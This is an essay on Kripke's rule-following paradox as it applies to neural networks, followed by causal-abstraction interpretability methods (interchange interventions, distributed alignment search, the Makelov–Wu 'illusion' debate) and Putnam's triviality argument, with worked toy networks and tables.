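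Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, argues that no physical feature of a computer determines whether it is adding or "quadding". Several readers objected that anyone who understood the wiring could check which it was doing. They are right that the outputs can be checked this way, unlike in the sceptic's original case, where the person has no wiring diagram to consult. Feser's stronger claim is that the wiring doesn't determine which outputs are correct.

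Kripke's point about breakdowns applies to the chip that runs the network. If a bit flips in memory and changes an output, the chip no longer computes what the weights specify, but this is a malfunction only if the chip was supposed to run that network. Interpretability researchers rarely have to worry about this. They usually study the network as a mathematical object, which can't break down, and the engineers who loaded the weights have already decided what the chip should compute.

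### Predicting outputs on untested inputs

Researchers can't run a language model on every input, so they still have to predict what it will do with new ones. This prediction problem is easy to confuse with the sceptic's question. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. They treat the training data as the finite history of use, and argue that success on finitely many further examples does not establish that a model has acquired a rule.

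Their experiments support the warning. On addition, their models were nearly perfect for numbers of lengths seen in training, but accuracy collapsed for longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but none prevented the collapse. In another test, they gave open models from 2024 and 2025 an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every intermediate step. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with 5-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Even at five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the steps. This is good evidence that a right answer doesn't show which procedure a model followed, although the steps a model writes down may also differ from its actual computation.

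Kripke's sceptic agrees that the person will say 125, and asks what makes 125 right. She makes no predictions about answers, although Barman and colleagues write that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse on longer numbers. If a model added million-digit numbers perfectly, she could still ask what makes its answers right. If it failed at six digits, she could suggest that it was correctly computing a function that changes at six digits. Whether the model will get the next sum right is an empirical question that more testing or a look at the weights would help to answer.

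### A network that almost adds

The two problems come apart completely in a network so small that there is nothing left to predict. This one has two inputs and one unit:

output = max(0, a + b)

The unit is a ReLU, so negative sums become 0. Suppose the network runs in standard 16-bit floating point, which keeps 11 significant binary digits. This format can represent every whole number up to 2048, but only even ones between 2048 and 4096. The exact sum of 2048 and 1 is 2049, halfway between 2048 and 2050. The usual rule rounds a tie to the neighbor whose last stored binary digit is 0, which here is 2048, so the network returns 2048 for 2048 + 1.

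A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible patterns, so the network has about 4.3 billion possible pairs of inputs. An ordinary computer could list the output for every pair. The complete list would still leave open which of these outputs are errors:

| a | b | output | if it is adding | if it is adding and replacing negative sums with 0 | if it is also rounding to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | correct | correct | correct |
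| 1 | −3 | 0 | wrong, should be −2 | correct | correct |
| 2048 | 1 | 2048 | wrong, should be 2049 | wrong, should be 2049 | correct |

The last column defines the function as whatever the network does, so the network never makes a mistake. If that were always the right description, no network could ever make one. In the first column, "it adds" is true in the way it is true of a pocket calculator, and anyone who uses that description has to explain why the calculator's failures don't count against the claim that it adds.

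### Idealizing the network

One reply is that the network is disposed to add but rounding prevents it. The philosopher Simon Blackburn defended a similar view of people. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there intact, so a person might also be disposed to give the right sum for numbers too long to read. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of object, while a person might need a brain the size of the universe to handle such numbers. We wouldn't call someone a potential world chess champion just because they would win with such a brain.

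The network does better than the person here. An engineer can run the same weights in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2048 + 1 gives 2049 and the same kind of rounding error first appears at 16,777,216 + 1. But the output for 1 and −3 is 0 at any precision, so to get addition we also have to idealize away the ReLU step. An engineer would probably say that ReLU is part of the design and rounding is a limitation of the format. That is sensible, but it relies on the designer's intentions.

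In other networks the rounding is useful. Take a network that adds two inputs A and B, each 0 or 1, then adds 2048 and subtracts it. With exact arithmetic, this gives 0, 1 or 2, the number of inputs that are on. In 16 bits, rounding erases a single active input, so the network gives 2 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, which makes it a detector for "A and B". Anyone who idealized the rounding away would take the network for a counter. This is a small example of Buechner's circle, because whether the rounding is noise depends on what we think the network is for.

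Jared Warren proposed a more careful version of dispositionalism. On his view, a person means addition if, in normal conditions, they give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and the share of other answers tends toward zero as they face more questions. Normal conditions exclude things like drunkenness and exhaustion. No such exclusion covers the one-unit network's error, because it rounds 2049 to 2048 every time while working properly. Whether its wrong answers are rare depends on the questions. It makes no errors on non-negative whole numbers that add up to 2048 or less, but it gets every odd sum between 2048 and 4096 wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more basic objection. A person who reliably gives the sum might mean some other function and be reliably wrong, and Warren can't rule this out by describing normal conditions unless the description includes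 what the person means.

### Simplicity

Addition may be the right interpretation because it is simpler than quaddition. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others and that the more natural ones are easier to mean. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", since its definition has to say what happens in two different cases. Burgess reports that Kripke considered a plainer appeal to simplicity and objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. Lewis's naturalness is not supposed to be a human measure, and Burgess leaves open how Kripke would answer Lewis. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

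Another objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing how simple different hypotheses are. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of human meaning, but it doesn't apply to networks, since nobody thinks a ReLU unit has privileged knowledge of its own function.

Simplicity works well against quus in this network, because no unit switches on at 57, so quus doesn't fit the outputs. It is less useful for choosing between the columns of the table. Addition is the simplest of the three functions but fits the outputs worst, while the 16-bit function fits perfectly but needs a rounding rule. To prefer addition, we have to accept some misfits in exchange for a shorter definition, and simplicity doesn't determine how many are acceptable. A researcher who already knows that the misfits are errors can ignore them, but the argument was supposed to establish that they are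 errors.

### The designer and the training objective

Most computers were built by someone to do something, and did not, as Kripke put it, fall from the sky. An output is an error if it isn't what the builder intended. Turner, in *Computational Intention*, makes a related point about programs. A mathematical definition of the greatest common divisor just describes a relation between three numbers, and it becomes a specification when someone decides that a program must satisfy it.

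This gives clear verdicts for the one-unit network, but they depend on where it is used. A weather station could use it to add the overnight change in temperature to the previous evening's reading. If the reading was 1 degree and the change was −3, the output of 0 is wrong. But 0 is right if a bank uses the same network to add a payment of −3 dollars to a balance of 1 dollar and display how much the customer can withdraw. In both places 2048 + 1 should probably be 2049, because neither the station nor the bank wanted the rounding.

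Feser answers that asking the programmer only confirms that nothing in the machine settles the matter. He is right, but this is a problem only for someone who expected the answer to be in the machine. Functionalists needed it there because they wanted to explain the mind by the brain's program, which nobody wrote. Interpretability researchers can accept that two identical networks make different mistakes because people built them for different jobs. The sceptic can still ask what the engineer meant by "add". If nothing settles that, then nothing settles what anyone means, and the problem is not special to networks.

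Training makes the intention harder to identify because engineers don't write the weights themselves. They choose examples and an objective (a score for how close the outputs are to the desired ones). Suppose they trained the one-unit network only on pairs of positive whole numbers with sums below 2048. All three functions in the table would get a perfect score, so the objective wouldn't settle the disputed cases. If the examples included larger sums and the engineers also computed the target answers in 16 bits, the target for 2048 + 1 would itself be 2048. Feser reports a similar argument by Buechner about natural selection, that for any program evolution might have given the brain, some other program would have had the same survival value.

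Several candidate standards of correctness apply to a language model at once. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, and a model that repeats a common arithmetic mistake may do well at that. Later training may reward correct sums, and a user may want a story character who is bad at arithmetic. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View*, asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate what it computes, and leaves the question open. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, hold that whether software can malfunction in the way other artifacts do depends on the level of abstraction at which one analyzes it. The choice of standard also affects whether a feature can misrepresent something, which is a problem for theories of content.

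### Kripke's community

Kripke's own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, accepts that no fact about an individual makes "plus" mean addition. Other people may still say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes are ordinary ones, such as forgetting to carry, rather than bizarre ones, such as answering "5" to 68 + 57. Talking this way is useful because someone who wants five apples needs to know whether the grocer will keep counting the way they do.

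*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies a similar view to language models. On this view, a machine can produce outputs that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues contrast a speaker, who takes part in such a practice, with a model under test, which is only compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. The contrast is weaker for a model that developers retrain on users' corrections. People can also judge a calculator by the rule for addition even though it takes no part in the practice, so someone who holds the community view can call 2048 the wrong answer even if the network isn't a rule-follower.

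It depends, however, on which community we ask. An accountant would reject 2048 + 1 = 2048. A programmer testing a chip against the floating-point standard would reject 2049, since the format can't hold that number and the standard specifies the rounding. Appealing to any community also has problems. Wright (1984) argued that the community is in no better position than the individual when it comes to objective meaning. A community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask what makes it a community of adders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if there are no facts about which rule anyone is following, it is hard to see how there could be a fact about whether people are following Kripke's rule for when to say that Jones means addition.

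*Machines of Meaning* (2024) tries to answer the sceptic by deriving norms from meaning. On this view, a speaker ought to say 125 because "plus" means addition. This may be the right order of explanation, but it assumes that "plus" already has a meaning, which the sceptic denies.

### Describing the mechanism without a norm

A researcher could avoid the dispute by refusing to call any output a mistake. The network returns the exact sum for some inputs, a rounded sum for others, and 0 when the sum is negative. That describes its outputs completely, and the formula and the rounding rule explain how it produces them. The researcher can also say exactly how close the network comes to addition: for non-negative whole numbers with sums up to 4096, it is never off by more than 1. The accountant and the programmer can both accept all of this.

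I think this is the best reply for most of interpretability. The regress about counting and quounting began because the rule was stated in words that somebody had to interpret. *Kripke's paradox and the Church–Turing thesis* (Sprevak, 2008) shows that the sceptic can extend the regress to a computer's most basic instructions. The sceptic asks whether "scan" meant scanning or "squanning", which gives the answer 5 when the symbol is 57. But a circuit doesn't have to understand the word "scan" to react to a voltage, and a researcher can check whether it reacts differently to 57. Disagreement about which of the one-unit network's outputs are wrong doesn't make its list of outputs or its single arithmetical step uncertain.

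The reply has a drawback, because researchers often describe networks by what they do when things go well. If a circuit in a language model gives the right sum for 97 of 100 inputs, they may say that it "performs addition" and treat the other three as noise. Without a norm, they can say only that the circuit agrees with addition on 97 inputs, and must then describe the other three. This is more work but usually more informative, since the three failures may all come from the same step.

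To repair a network, an engineer needs to know what it should compute as well as what it does compute. Removing the ReLU step, so that 1 and −3 give −2, would correct the weather station's network but introduce an error into the bank's.

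## The interventionist view: experiments on the network fix its algorithm

The one-unit network returns 2048 for 2048 + 1 whether or not anyone calls that a mistake. Interventionists think equally objective facts determine which algorithm a network runs. These facts are about how the network responds when someone changes its internal values.

On the interventionist view, an algorithm determines both its answers and what each answer would have been if one of its steps had come out differently. For example, the XOR algorithm "(A or B) and not (A and B)" gives the answer no when both inputs are on, but it would give yes if the "A and B" step had come out false. A network that runs this algorithm must therefore contain something that an experimenter can change, with both inputs still on, to get a yes. Two networks with identical outputs can differ in this respect, and the difference is physical,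 so it counts as a fact even by Quine's standard.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can hold claims about a network's algorithm to the strictest standard of testing because they can change any value inside the network. Under the definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), a network runs an algorithm if the algorithm correctly simplifies the network's causal structure, possibly after a recoding of the network's activations.

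### Causal models and interventions

A causal model M = (V, F) consists of a set of variables V and a set of rules F, where each variable X has a rule F_X that computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model, since its units are variables and its weighted sums and ReLUs are rules. An algorithm becomes one when we treat each of its steps as a variable. Run(M) denotes the values of all the variables after every rule has been applied.

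A hard intervention on a model M replaces the rule F_X, which normally determines the variable X, with a constant v. The resulting model is written M[X ← v]. Variables that depend on X are then recomputed using the new value, as the output was when the experimenter set h2 to zero in the XOR network.

An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that sets a variable X to the value it had in another run. The experimenter runs the model M on a source input s and records the value of X, written X(s), then runs M on a base input b with X fixed at X(s). The result is Run(M[input ← b, X ← X(s)]). This keeps X within the values it has on real inputs, whereas setting a unit to 1,000 might reveal little about what it normally does.

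### When an algorithm abstracts a network

Let L be the network and H the algorithm, both written as causal models. Comparing them requires two maps. One, τ, converts the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and the other, ω, converts interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

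τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

In words, changing the network and then describing the result in the algorithm's terms gives the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it.

Constructive abstraction is a stricter relation. Each variable X of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables, Π_X, and no two groups overlap. A map π_X converts the values in the group into a value of X. Network variables outside every group are ignored. Together these maps determine a pair (τ_π, ω_π), and H is a constructive abstraction of L if that pair satisfies the equation above. Researchers usually define the maps for intermediate steps only on values that occur for some input, so in practice they test the equation with interchange interventions.

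### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The answer is yes for two circles and two stars, and also for a circle with a star and a square with a moon. It is no for two circles and a star with a moon. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

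Their network takes four inputs, x1 to x4, which are each 0 or 1 here. It has two hidden layers of four ReLU units, h1 to h4 and k1 to k4, and one ReLU output, y. An output of 0 means yes and a positive output means no. These are the weights, with a row for each sending unit and a column for each receiving unit:

```
W1 =  1  -1   0   0     W2 =  1  -1   1   0     W3 =   1
     -1   1   0   0           1  -1   1   0            1
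      0   0   1  -1          -1   1   0   1           -0.99
      0   0  -1   1          -1   1   0   1           -0.99
```

Written out, the network computes:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- h3 = max(0, x3 − x4) and h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)
- k1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and k2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
- k3 = h1 + h2 and k4 = h3 + h4
- y = max(0, k1 + k2 − 0.99 × k3 − 0.99 × k4)

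The sum h1 + h2 is 0 if the left pair is the same and 1 if it is different, and h3 + h4 does the same job for the right pair. Copies of the paper can show the last two output weights as +0.99, but the example works only if they are negative:

| left pair | right pair | k1 + k2 | k3 + k4 | y with −0.99 | y with +0.99 | correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 (yes) | 0 (yes) | yes |
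| different | same | 1 | 1 | 0.01 (no) | 1.99 (no) | no |
| same | different | 1 | 1 | 0.01 (no) | 1.99 (no) | no |
| different | different | 0 | 2 | 0 (yes) | 1.98 (no) | yes |

With positive weights, the network would get the last row wrong. *Causal Abstraction* contains a larger version of the same network, and its output formula also subtracts these two terms. The weights can't be exactly −1 either, because y would then be 0 in every row.

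To match the algorithm to the network, we assign the left comparison to the group {h1, h2} and the right comparison to {h3, h4}. Each map checks whether the two units in its group are equal, which they are only when both are 0. The four k units belong to no group.

Now take (1, 0, 1, 1) as the base input, where the left pair is different and the right pair is the same. Take (0, 0, 0, 1) as the source, where it is the other way round. An interchange intervention on the left comparison replaces h1 and h2 in the base run with their values from the source run:

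| run | h1, h2, h3, h4 | k1, k2, k3, k4 | y | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| source | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| base with h1 and h2 from the source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm gives the same result. If its left comparison comes from the source and its right from the base, both are "same", and the answer is yes. Neither input gives a yes in an ordinary run, so the intervention hasn't just copied the source's answer. The 16 possible inputs make 256 pairs of base and source, and the network and the algorithm agree on all of them, because everything after the first hidden layer depends on h1 and h2 only through their sum.

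A rival algorithm could compare x1 with x3 and x2 with x4, then compare the results. For inputs of 0 and 1, it gives the same answer as the original algorithm in all 16 cases, since both output yes exactly when the number of 1s is even. But this network can't be running it. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both leave every hidden unit at 0, although x1 equals x3 only in the first, so no recoding of the hidden units could recover that comparison. The interventionist therefore has a reason to reject a rival that fits all the behavior, which Quine's linguist lacked.

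### Why correlations are not enough

Before interventions became common, researchers often relied on probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about the property, but the network may not use that information, or may use it differently than the researcher thinks.

The unit k3, for example, is 0 whenever the left pair is the same and 1 whenever it is different, so a probe on k3 would be right every time. But suppose we assign the left comparison to k3 and repeat the experiment above. Changing k3 from 1 to 0 in the base run raises y from 0.01 to 1, and the answer is still no, although the algorithm predicts yes. The units k1 and k2 have already used the old left comparison, and the intervention on k3 doesn't update them.

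Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often an assignment passes such tests. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = matching outputs ÷ interchange interventions tested

Over all 256 pairs of base and source, the assignment to {h1, h2} has an IIA of 100% and the assignment to k3 has an IIA of 62.5%, even though probing doesn't distinguish them. Most of that 62.5% comes from the half of the pairs in which the left comparison has the same result for the base and source, so the intervention changes nothing and the network passes automatically. When the intervention does change k3, the network passes only a quarter of the time.

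Trained networks rarely match an algorithm in every intervention, which brings back the problem of the calculator's errors. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that if a network matches an algorithm in 97% of interventions, another algorithm with the exceptions written into it could match perfectly, and that strictly speaking the network runs the second one. They think the simpler algorithm may still explain more, but the interventions alone don't establish this.

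### Distributed alignment search

In the network that compares pairs, each step has its own units because someone chose the weights by hand. Training usually spreads a step across many units that also do other work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a two-unit network how this can hide an algorithm. The network computes "x1 and x2", but its hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees:

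- h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
- h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2
- output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive output means yes

Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we want to replace the value of x1. The algorithm predicts a yes, because both inputs would then be on. Copying h1 from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is a no. If we instead rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are x1 and x2 again. Replacing the first coordinate with the source's and then restoring the rotation gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, a yes. The hidden layer has the algorithm's causal structure, but it is spread across both units.

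Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method they introduced, finds a suitable rotation automatically:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many dimensions of that layer to assign to each of the algorithm's variables.
2. The algorithm supplies the training targets. For each base and source, the researcher runs it with one variable taken from the source and records the answer.
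3. The network processes both inputs, and DAS multiplies each list of activations by a rotation matrix R.
4. DAS replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish its computation.
5. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. The researcher measures the IIA, ideally on inputs that played no part in choosing R.

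The intervention in steps 3 and 4 has a compact formula. If D is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I is the identity matrix, the new activations are

R⁻¹((I − D)R·h(base) + D·R·h(source))

The rotation is a simple alignment map, which invertibly recodes the activations into new variables that the researcher matches to an algorithm's steps. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found IIA of around 85% on a simple reasoning task, even on inputs unlike those used to find the alignment.

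### What the original experiment found

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that had learned the two-pairs task from examples. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the trained network answered perfectly, even for objects it had never seen. They then tried three algorithms that all solve the task but have different intermediate steps. These are the best scores in any layer, where 0.50 is about what guessing would give:

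| intermediate steps in the algorithm | DAS | search over groups of neurons | neurons closest to the DAS solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| compares both pairs | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| compares the left pair only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| stores the identity of the first object | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

A researcher who looked only at groups of neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't compare the pairs. With rotations, the obvious algorithm fits perfectly. The algorithm that compares only the left pair also fits well, but it barely conflicts with the obvious one, since it makes the same left comparison and leaves everything else to one final step. The low scores in the last row show that DAS couldn't make just any algorithm fit. The scores are the best of three runs, though, and come from the data used to find the rotation.

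The researchers also tested DAS on an untrained network that answered at random. When the network was small, DAS couldn't raise the IIA above chance. When the hidden layer was hundreds of times larger than the input, the IIA rose because DAS had many more random directions to search. They took these results as evidence that DAS doesn't create behavior the network lacks, but the results also show that a high IIA means less in a very wide layer.

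A second experiment showed that even a perfect score can mislead. The language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a set of dimensions with an IIA of 1.00 for the step "the first word implies the second". The same dimensions also split into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the intervention worked even though the model had only stored the two words there. The same check on the two-pairs network scored 0.51, so its "same or different" value wasn't just a copy of the objects.

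### An intervention through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that DAS can succeed without finding anything the network uses. Their toy network takes one number, x, and returns it unchanged:

- h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x
- output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The natural description is that h3 carries x to the output. A probe could read x from h1, but h1 has no effect on anything. h2 is called dormant because it would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0.

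With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, replacing h3 gives an output of 5, as expected. If DAS instead chooses the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2, the source is further along this direction than the base because its h1 is larger. To make up the difference, the intervention adds 2 to both h1 and h2. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

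The same thing happens for every base and source, so this direction has an IIA of 100%. But the intervention used the variation in h1, which doesn't affect the output, to activate h2, which no input activates. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that names Mary and John, then names John again as the giver of some milk and stops before the recipient, the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how it passes along the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant contribution from the feed-forward layer (MLP) in block 8. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries the position, both in that MLP and in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that the next weights ignore:

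| what the experimenters replaced | drop in the preference for the right name | answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| the whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| the DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

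The MLP direction lost most of its effect, as expected if it worked like h1 and h2 in the toy network, while the residual-stream direction lost little. Their strongest evidence came from a control in which they trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This had an even larger effect than the original MLP direction, so the effect depended on the layer's location in the model and not on what the layer had learned.

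### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the weights into the output are (0, 2, 1), so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect the output. Removing the part of h3 that has no effect leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so by this test even h3 is an illusion.

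The result depends on whether we rescale the remaining vector to length 1 before patching. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect. With rescaling, it keeps all of its effect and the output moves to 5. Neither version of the test favors h3, so the test can't explain why h3 is the right answer in the toy network. This doesn't affect the evidence from GPT-2 as much, because there the test did separate the two directions and the random-weight control supported the result.

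Wu and colleagues also thought that DAS had found nothing in the MLP. They repeated the experiment and got an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They distrusted the measure of preference because it can fall by half without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that GPT-2 spreads this signal over several components, so replacing one of them may not be enough to change the answer. Their defense is reasonable, but a 4% IIA is still poor evidence that the MLP holds the variable.

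Makelov and colleagues had also made the larger GPT-2 XL swap one fact for another, such as putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov's team had trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. An algorithm that always returns the source's answer would pass that test, so passing it is weak evidence of where the model stores facts.

The exchange settled less than either title suggests. Both sides think the residual-stream direction is real, and neither thinks the MLP direction shows how GPT-2 solves the task. They disagree about the word "illusion", since Wu and colleagues regard these directions as ordinary facts about the geometry of activations. The toy network does show that IIA alone is not enough, because a perfect score shows only that an intervention can control the output. The network may use a different pathway when nobody is intervening.

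### Testing whether a pathway is natural

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study how often interventions create states that the network never enters by itself. They give a geometric reason to expect such states. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and outside the disc. They found such states with three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

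According to Grant and colleagues, a departure that doesn't affect later layers is usually harmless, but one that activates a hidden pathway can be what they call pernicious. Whether it is harmful depends on the claim being made. Switching on h2 in the toy network is fine for someone who only wants to control the output, but it undermines the claim that the network normally computes its answer that way.

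Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers didn't change, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions relied on them. They then trained DAS on the altered models, using a task about choosing "he" or "she". When the pathways involved unusual activity in individual units, 81–100% of DAS's successful interventions got most of their effect from the planted pathways. DAS searches for whatever changes the output, so a pathway that the model never uses can meet its criterion as well as the real mechanism does.

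Measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones didn't expose these cases. On the same task, two common distance measures did worse than chance, because the misleading interventions were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen had more success when they held units later in the network within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This test worked well if the pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges, but was unreliable if every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

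The results for unaltered models are more encouraging. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, DAS still found interventions that worked when the researchers barred it from the directions that carried the genuine signal, and about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied on out-of-range units. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare in ordinary experiments, but the test could have missed any that keep every unit within its normal range.

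### Several correct abstractions

Even if an experimenter could rule out every hidden pathway, more than one algorithm might still pass all the remaining tests. Sometimes this is harmless. In the first XOR network, for instance, both the counting description and the "or" description pass every interchange intervention on h1 and h2, as long as an output of 0 or less counts as a no. The "or" is true whenever the count in h1 is at least 1, so the "or" description treats counts of 1 and 2 as the same value. An interventionist can accept both descriptions as true at different levels of detail.

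The toy network of Makelov and colleagues is harder, because its two descriptions put the same variable in different places. In an appendix, they rotate the hidden layer so that the "illusory" direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, becomes one of the axes. That coordinate then holds x/√2, which the output layer multiplies by √2, so it carries x to the output as h3 did in the original description. Of the other two new coordinates, one varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the other is always 0.

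Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar recoding of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components. They expect explanations that mix attention heads and MLPs to be more complicated and less principled, because the two seem to do different kinds of work. This is a good reason to prefer their account of GPT-2, but it relies on the model's architecture and a preference for simplicity as well as on intervention results.

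Wu and colleagues accept that the toy network has more than one correct causal abstraction. They say that testing more of the hidden variables can distinguish between some candidates, but they expect sufficiently complex models to have several fully correct abstractions, especially when the algorithm is much simpler than the network. The interventionist can therefore reject many algorithms on causal grounds, including some that predict every output. To narrow the candidates to one, the interventionist must also specify which alignment maps are allowed, because Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm.

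## The triviality objection: with free mappings, every network implements every algorithm

Philosophers worried about over-flexible mappings long before anyone tried to interpret a neural network. If every object runs every program, it is trivial to say that a particular object runs a particular program. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, mentions an early version from the 1970s, when Ian Hinckfuss pointed out that a bucket of water sitting in the sun has the functional organization of a human being if we group the water's states suitably.

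### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known proof in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite-state automata, which are machines defined by a list of states and a rule for which state comes next. His example alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA. Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements this automaton between 12:00 and 12:07. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument in detail:

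1. The rock's total physical state never repeats, because changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings always affect it slightly.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals. Let s1 be the collection of total states the rock goes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second, and so on up to s7. None of these collections overlap.
3. Define a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and b as "s2 or s4 or s6".
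4. Match a to A and b to B. The rock then goes through abababa, just as the automaton requires.

The same method works for any automaton of this kind, as long as the rock keeps changing. We label each new state of the rock with the state the automaton would be in at that time. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation.

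Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If that view is correct and a rock runs every program, then rocks have minds. He accepted that a rock can't implement an automaton with inputs and outputs if these must be of a particular physical kind. But he argued that any object with the right input-output behavior implements every automaton with that behavior, however different their internal states are. Functionalism would then be no better than behaviorism, since saying which program a person runs would add nothing to a description of how the person behaves. This more limited claim is the one that matters for neural networks, because it implies that a network implements every algorithm that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

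### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objected that Putnam's match holds only for what happened to the rock that day. If someone had shone a lamp on it at 12:03, it might have entered a state that has no label. An automaton can also have rules that it doesn't use on a given run, such as "C leads to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. An object implements an automaton only if it would follow each rule when put in the state that rule applies to. Some critics also complain that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a natural physical state, but Chalmers didn't rely on this complaint, because he doubted that there was an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out Putnam's mapping.

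However, Chalmers showed that this requirement is easy to meet. An object needs only a clock, which is a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, which is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's states with the series of automaton states that begins at the automaton's starting state. With the dial at 2, we begin from a state that the first series missed, and we continue with further dial settings until we have used all the automaton's states. The object would then follow all the automaton's rules, including those it never uses.

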